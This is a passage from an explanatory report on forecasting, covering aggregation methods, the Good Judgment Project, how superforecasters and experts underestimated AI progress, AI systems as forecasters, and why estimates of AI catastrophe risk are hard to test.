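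They also argue that the push should start from the base rate, meaning how often such events normally happen, and not from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. In the regulator example, suppose that similar complaints have led to an investigation 10% of the time. The group's 29% is then a sign that this case is more serious than usual, and doubling its distance from the base rate in log-odds gives 61%, compared with 15% when the push starts from 50%.

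Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared the methods on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts. These are Brier scores on the shorter scale:

| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Saying 36% every time (the share of questions that resolved "yes") | 0.230 |
| Ordinary average | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
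| Average log-odds | 0.116 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied by 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Average log-odds, pushed away from 36% | 0.106 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking people at all, and the more sophisticated formulas add a little more. That extra gain may be exaggerated because, as Sevilla himself warns, he chose the 1.55 and the 36% after seeing the results. A multiplier of 2 is larger than his data support, so the 15% in the example is probably too extreme even if the base rate is 50%.

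### The Good Judgment Project

The strongest evidence about these methods comes from the four IARPA tournaments of 2011 to 2015, in which five university-based teams competed. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. IARPA had hoped that teams would beat the plain average of a crowd by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. According to Tetlock, the project passed the fourth-year target in the first year. He blames the other teams' failure to do so on mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise, and says his own team had a much better project manager.

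Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the project's best method beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. It was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This last figure is less impressive than it sounds, since many of those forecasts came late in a question's life, when the answer may have been fairly clear. They also estimate how much each part of the strategy helped:

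| What the project did | Estimated contribution | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruited and kept better forecasters | About 10% of the project's advantage | Forecasters in the other research programmes |
| Trained forecasters | About 10% | Forecasters without training |
| Used teams or prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes | About 10% | Forecasters working alone |
| Combined forecasts with an algorithm | A further 35% | The plain average |

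These figures can't be added together because each comes from a different comparison. Besides extremizing, the algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters who had better records or put in more effort.

The project assigned people to training and teams largely at random, so its results for both are more trustworthy than most findings about expert judgement. In the first year, forecasters got either no training, training in probability, or training in scenarios, which a later section covers. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Its benefits lasted the whole forecasting season.

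Average Brier scores from the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, show how accuracy changed while a question was open:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

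Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50, and untrained people working alone did only slightly better in the first week. They were graduates with an above-average interest in politics, and the questions stayed open for months, not decades.

The training aimed to correct biases, which are errors in a consistent direction, such as always expecting too much change. But *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the tournament data and found that training, teamwork and elite teams all worked mainly by reducing noise. Noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome, for example when a forecaster reacts to an irrelevant news story. A simple average of many forecasts also removes noise, which may partly explain why it is so hard to beat by much.

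### How superforecasters earned their title

At the end of each season, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. It selected them solely by their rank over the season, which lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). After the first year, it selected 60 people and divided them into five teams of 12.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters avoided falling back towards the average for two years in a row. If many of them had only been lucky, their scores should have moved back towards the average the following year, so some of their skill must be real.

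It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage comes from the individuals themselves. They were given a flattering title and talented teammates, and they worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the label. Tetlock says extremizing adds little to superforecasters' forecasts because they already know each other's arguments. In many cases it can bring an ordinary crowd almost up to their level, so an organisation that can't recruit superforecasters may not lose much.

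Superforecasters' record also covers only short periods. The 199 questions in the first two years stayed open for between 2 and 418 days. Tetlock says that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead. That is a remarkable lead, but it is still less than a year. Nobody has selected a superforecaster for being right about events 30 years away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock allow that the gains from better forecasting may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, though they think that even this could save a massive number of lives in expectation.

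### Questions that nobody can settle yet

A forecast about 2070 can't be scored against the outcome for decades, and the forecaster may die before then. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. The organisers split forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to search hard for the truth, the best way to match its answer is to search hard too.

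An experiment with 1,284 people recruited online compared ways of rewarding forecasts. Participants answered ten questions on topics such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, and all the answers were known within a month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that its winners would be drawn by lot. On the main measure, the group matching the panel was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the matching group did slightly worse.

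The method can also handle questions that will never resolve. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimate how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. An ordinary tournament could not score these estimates, because nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without a mask mandate.

Forecasters who are scored on how closely they agree with each other can win whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three can win by answering zero, or by copying 100 million from a quick web search. The proposed solution is to include one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious, so that they have to do the work to match her. This assumes that everyone who does the work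 expects the others to reach the same answer. That might be roughly true for pandemics, but well-informed people who have thought about AI for years disagree enormously.

Scoring people this way can also make them hide their views. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 30% chance of happening, but expects the other group's median to be 3%, does best by writing 3%. Karger and colleagues reply that good forecasters have little reason to expect bias from other good forecasters, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. But both that record and their experiment are based on questions with fairly quick answers. If both groups make the same mistake about the distant future, they will still score very well because they agree with each other.

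They also argue that a forecaster can safely use information that only one person has found, such as an article in a language few people read, because someone on the other team will probably find it too. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). This works for an overlooked article, but an unpopular argument also has to persuade people, because the score depends on the other team's median, which will hardly move unless about half the team is convinced.

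## How accurate have forecasters been about AI progress?

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about the year 2100. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their best arguments, because the organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The specialists began more worried about AI than the superforecasters and remained so. The next section covers the long-range estimates.

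By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, so the organisers could check the short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, which show that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

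| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams from school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because a language model that gets better at contest problems usually gets better at exams too. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen only if they were independent. The forecasters made one mistake, about how fast language models would improve, and it affected their answers to all four questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence against superforecasters in general, though it was just as bad for anyone who relied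 on their AI forecasts in 2022.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on green technology but less accurate on AI.

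Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

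Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Even the median forecast showed only weak signs of beating the first rule, and none of beating the second. The institute attributes this to the many questions about improbable events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts that no country will use a nuclear weapon scores very well until a country uses one. Predicting no change on the MATH benchmark, however, would have been very inaccurate. The success of the simple rules therefore depends on the mix of questions, and people worried about AI mainly want to know about the cases where the rules fail.

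In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. After a year, actual performance lay in "the far right tail" of what its forecasters had predicted, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Steinhardt and AI experts he had talked to had also guessed too low. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023. A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports that his forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters were too low by the widest margin. So it was possible to get these questions roughly right in 2022, at least for someone who knew the field and had recently underestimated its progress.

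### A panel that keeps answering

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show whether people learn from being wrong, which a tournament held once cannot. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that ask computer scientists, economists, technologists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for numerical forecasts of AI's future capabilities, use and effects. Each wave of questions covers a different topic, and panelists explain their reasoning in writing.

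In the fourth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast how well AI models would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed.

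A note below the institute's post makes this a little less dramatic. The test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two. On a benchmark this small, a handful of problems can make a forecast miss by a wide margin. The panel's median also hid a lot of disagreement, as a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

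By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panelists' average forecasts of AI's importance had risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI would rank by 2040 among the technologies of history. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people's answers stayed within one level of their earlier ones, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

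The wave also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel defined AGI as a system on the market that does nearly all the non-physical work of skilled professionals, does it better than 90% of them, and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

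The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes another event happens. That assumption has only an 80% chance of being true, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The forecast is also about when panelists will agree that AGI exists, so a system could meet the definition for years while a majority of them remained unconvinced.

In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. Four years later, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'.

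For its near-term forecasts, the panel used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

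### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), one of the panelists, compared 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself with what had happened. For other people's forecasts, he mainly checked whether AI reached the predicted level before or after the date they gave. For his own forecasts on the panel, he also checked whether the result fell inside the range he had set.

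Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and calls his own forecasts there "rushed".

| What he forecast | Todd's forecast | State of play in October 2026 |
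| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April; Todd thinks 6 is on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
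| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic |

He counts the first two as misses and the other three as inside his ranges. He had expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most people did, but AI still reached the level he expected for 2030 more than three years early. In a March 2025 article, he also described what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. About three of those expectations were on track, and progress was faster than he expected on three or four others.

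Because Todd wrote in October, his method was almost bound to find forecasts that were too low before it found ones that were too high. Benchmark records only go up, so a forecast of 32% by December is already wrong if AI has reached 94%, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year is over. For example, Todd thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too optimistic, but he couldn't yet count it as an error. Five forecasts by one person are also a small sample. Still, the timing of the count doesn't explain the gap between 32% and 94%.

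Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

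Some of the most accurate numbers came from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 about an unusually fast takeoff. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Anyone can check *AI 2027* because it gives dates and quantities, which most workshop scenarios lack.

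### A crowd that got the benchmarks right

There are exceptions to "almost everyone", and one is quite large. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The figures in brackets include OpenAI's o3 model, whose scores came out around the time of the survey.

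| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |
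| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This crowd's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. About half a year later, Todd predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than the crowd had predicted for the end of 2025, and he was more optimistic than most of the expert panel.

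These forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, or very slightly better. Following the field closely may have mattered more than believing its most dramatic predictions, but the two can't be separated in this survey because nearly everyone who answered did both.

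### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters often start from a base rate, and no AI had won a gold medal at the Olympiad before 2025. This may explain why superforecasters, whose training stresses base rates, gave a gold medal only a 2.3% chance. But they expected too much progress in green technology, so a general distrust of change doesn't explain their forecasts. A better description of the 2022 results is that superforecasters discounted the experts' optimism. Doing so improves forecasts when experts are too optimistic about their own field, but makes them worse when experts are already too cautious. The habit doesn't seem permanent, since superforecasters now expect AGI and AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts do.

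Forecasters may also have erred because they had few past cases to learn from. In 2022 nobody had many years of MATH scores to extrapolate from. Epoch AI suggests that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data about those effects. A lack of data helps explain why forecasts missed by so much, but it doesn't explain why most of the errors on AI capabilities were underestimates, since it should produce errors in both directions. By December 2025 forecasters had also seen benchmark scores rise quickly for years, yet the expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was still far too low.

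The speed of the trend explains more of the errors. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, although when performance grows exponentially the first rise is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, at the end of 2025.

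Revenue is a clearer test because its unit of measurement is undisputed. Many of the people who explained their answers to AI Digest expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew about 4.8 times, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. A small part of the error came from an outdated figure in the survey, which gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from unusually fast growth.

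The panel's METR forecasts fit the same pattern. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 in December implies that the time horizon doubles roughly every seven months, but one model then doubled it within three weeks. Forecasters who assume smooth progress can be right about the average pace and still be badly wrong on a given date, because progress jumps when companies release new models.

Forecasters can overestimate progress, rather than underestimate it, when scores are near the top of a benchmark's scale. AI Digest's forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model got 81%. On Cybench, where scores had more room to rise, their forecast was 20 points too low. Some of them had not extrapolated the trend. Others misjudged companies' behaviour rather than models' capabilities, because they thought companies would avoid publishing good hacking scores that would attract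 scrutiny.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Forecasters who are wrong about FrontierMath may still be right about harm, but errors about capability and harm go together when the lack of a capability is the main obstacle to the harm. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to people with only basic training. Biosecurity experts made a similar mistake in a study of 46 of them and 22 top forecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025. Most of the experts had predicted that models would not cross a critical threshold before 2030, but models had already crossed it in early 2025.

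Even these two questions could resolve "yes" without anyone being hurt. A company changed a rating, and models passed a test. Whether anyone is hurt also depends on who wants to make such a weapon, what else they would need, and how well the safeguards work.

Many other harms are much less closely tied to benchmark scores. Models improved faster than most forecasters, including Todd, expected, but these forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on national income or employment by now. AI Digest's forecasters expected more public alarm about technology than there was. RE-Bench is meant to track AI's ability to do AI research, but its problems are well defined and give quick feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code. Good scores therefore don't show that AI can replace researchers.

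Benchmark scores are almost useless for judging the risks of companion chatbots, because a teenager can become dependent on a model that is bad at mathematics, while a much better model might send her to a counsellor. A more relevant question, in the expert panel's eighth wave, was whether AI would make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Among experts, 68% answered "worse", as did 67% of the public but only 51% of superforecasters. These answers are opinions with no resolution criteria, so nobody will be able to score them in 2046.

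The benchmark errors are a reason to distrust any estimate of harm that assumes models will stay weak for years. But they are a poor guide to whose judgement of the harm itself to prefer, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views of long-run risk.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become better at forecasting. The institute runs ForecastBench, which asks them about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that the models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from Metaculus and found that by mid-2025 they had passed ordinary crowds but not the best humans.

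In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, with xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters out irrelevant or old results, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

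ForecastBench has two kinds of question. The institute generates "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which is not too surprising, since they are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates. Market questions often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions too.

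Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected within weeks. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* mainly criticizes the use of human scores from July 2024. The institute hasn't asked superforecasters for new forecasts since then, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare their old scores with those of AI systems answering different questions two years later. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are much of what makes them good.

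The objection is fair. The institute warns that its adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. The randomised results from Tetlock's project also support Good Judgment's point about teams. The benchmark therefore shows parity with superforecasters who were working at a disadvantage.

Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The copier line* examines 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and finds that 442 of 527 AI entries did significantly worse than the price they could have copied. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. A high score on market questions may therefore show that a system can read a price, which doesn't help when a question has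 no market, as is usually the case for questions such as whether a chatbot update will hurt teenagers.

The other evidence comes from Metaculus, where human professionals and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions each season, so the comparison doesn't depend on an old human baseline. A score below zero means that a team of the best bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
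| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In its reply to the institute, Good Judgment pointed out that the professionals had led every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", but that soon went out of date. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring results in September, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported the summer ones on 1 December. The summer gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions, so the contest can't show who was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, scoring −12.08, so an organisation that picks a bot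 at random shouldn't expect the best one's accuracy.

Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close to doing so (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems then held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in AI systems being seen as good forecasters, whereas Good Judgment has the opposite interest.

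This change also came sooner than Alexander expected. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that the best AI systems were slightly behind the top professionals and would catch up in about six months. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that the best AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

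If that holds, forecasts will become very cheap. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, which limits how many questions anyone can ask. But he also asks how far the systems' accuracy will carry over to other kinds of question, starting with conditional ones. A health ministry may want to know whether more teenagers will confide in chatbots, but it also wants to know how many would talk to a counsellor if the government banned companion chatbots for under-18s, and how many would if it didn't. As with the estimates of Covid deaths under different policies, nobody can check both answers, however good the forecaster's record on ordinary questions.

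## Can forecasters put a reliable number on AI catastrophe?

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. This eightfold gap remained after four months of discussion, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. People outside the tournament disagree even more. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". So far Hinton seems to be right, because nobody has found a way to show which estimates are reliable.

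### Different numbers for different disasters

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-related catastrophe, which it defined as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

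| Assumption about AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 and 2100 differ by a factor of five depending on the answer to a question about the next four years. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, so anyone who expects that to continue has reason to look at the bottom row.

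The increase in experts' estimates from 3% in 2022 to 5% in 2026 doesn't show that experts became more worried, because the first figure is for extinction and the second is for a catastrophe that most people could survive. The second should be higher even if nobody's views have changed. The experts were also different people. According to comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the 2022 experts, across all subjects, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in human extinction.

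Lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster changes the numbers much more. The 2026 panel also forecast whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. A newspaper could accurately report that experts put the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 at either 2% or 62%, depending on the threshold it used.

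*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if business continues as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in financial losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, so the financial threshold is much closer to harms that already occur than the deaths of 800 million people would be.

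The format of the question matters too. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but even a tenfold effect on them would be bigger than the gap between the two groups.

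### Whom to believe

One way to choose between 0.38% and 3% is to check whose forecasts have been more accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

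So a minister who decides to trust good forecasters still doesn't know how worried to be, because she can't defend 0.38% with the superforecasters' records or 3% with the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks. Forecasting skill may still help with long-range questions, since many of the 38 questions had little to do with AI and a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. More questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead tend to give higher or lower estimates of the risk.

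Another possible clue from the tournament is that participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Karger and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, and made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that supports their views, and who do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon.

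The suspicion is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right. Someone who expects AI to be harmless until it far surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People can also misjudge their colleagues' opinions without being wrong about AI.

### How many quiet years would be enough?

Suppose someone says that a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each case, and it hasn't happened yet. How many cases without a disaster would show that 1% is too high? If the cases are independent and the true chance is p, the probability of n cases in a row without a disaster is:

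(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly reject a claim when it would make the results less than 5% likely. For a claim of 1%, that takes 299 cases, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Lower claims take longer to reject:

| Claimed chance per case | Cases without a disaster needed to reject it |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Forecasts of whether humanity will survive to 2100 can be tested only once. The superforecasters put the chance of survival at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters' number by a factor of only 1.03. Counting each year as a separate case doesn't help much, because the years aren't independent and AI keeps changing, so a year without catastrophe in 2026 would be little evidence about the risk from AI in 2060.

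Earthquake forecasters also work with tiny probabilities, but they can divide the world into thousands of boxes, each covering a small region and period. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates 2,000 to 20,000 boxes, each with a 0.1% chance of an event. It recommends checking beforehand whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Forecasts of human extinction would clearly fail this check, because there is only one world to observe.

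Even with more cases, the Brier score would barely separate a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. The expected penalty for a wrong probability is the squared distance from the true one. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% understates the danger tenfold, but the penalty is only 0.009², or 0.000081. That is less than the 0.0001 penalty for the negligible error of saying 51% when the true chance is 50%.

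Luck easily outweighs a penalty this small. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% for each then gets a better score than one who correctly said 1%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score will give people too much encouragement to predict very small or zero probabilities.

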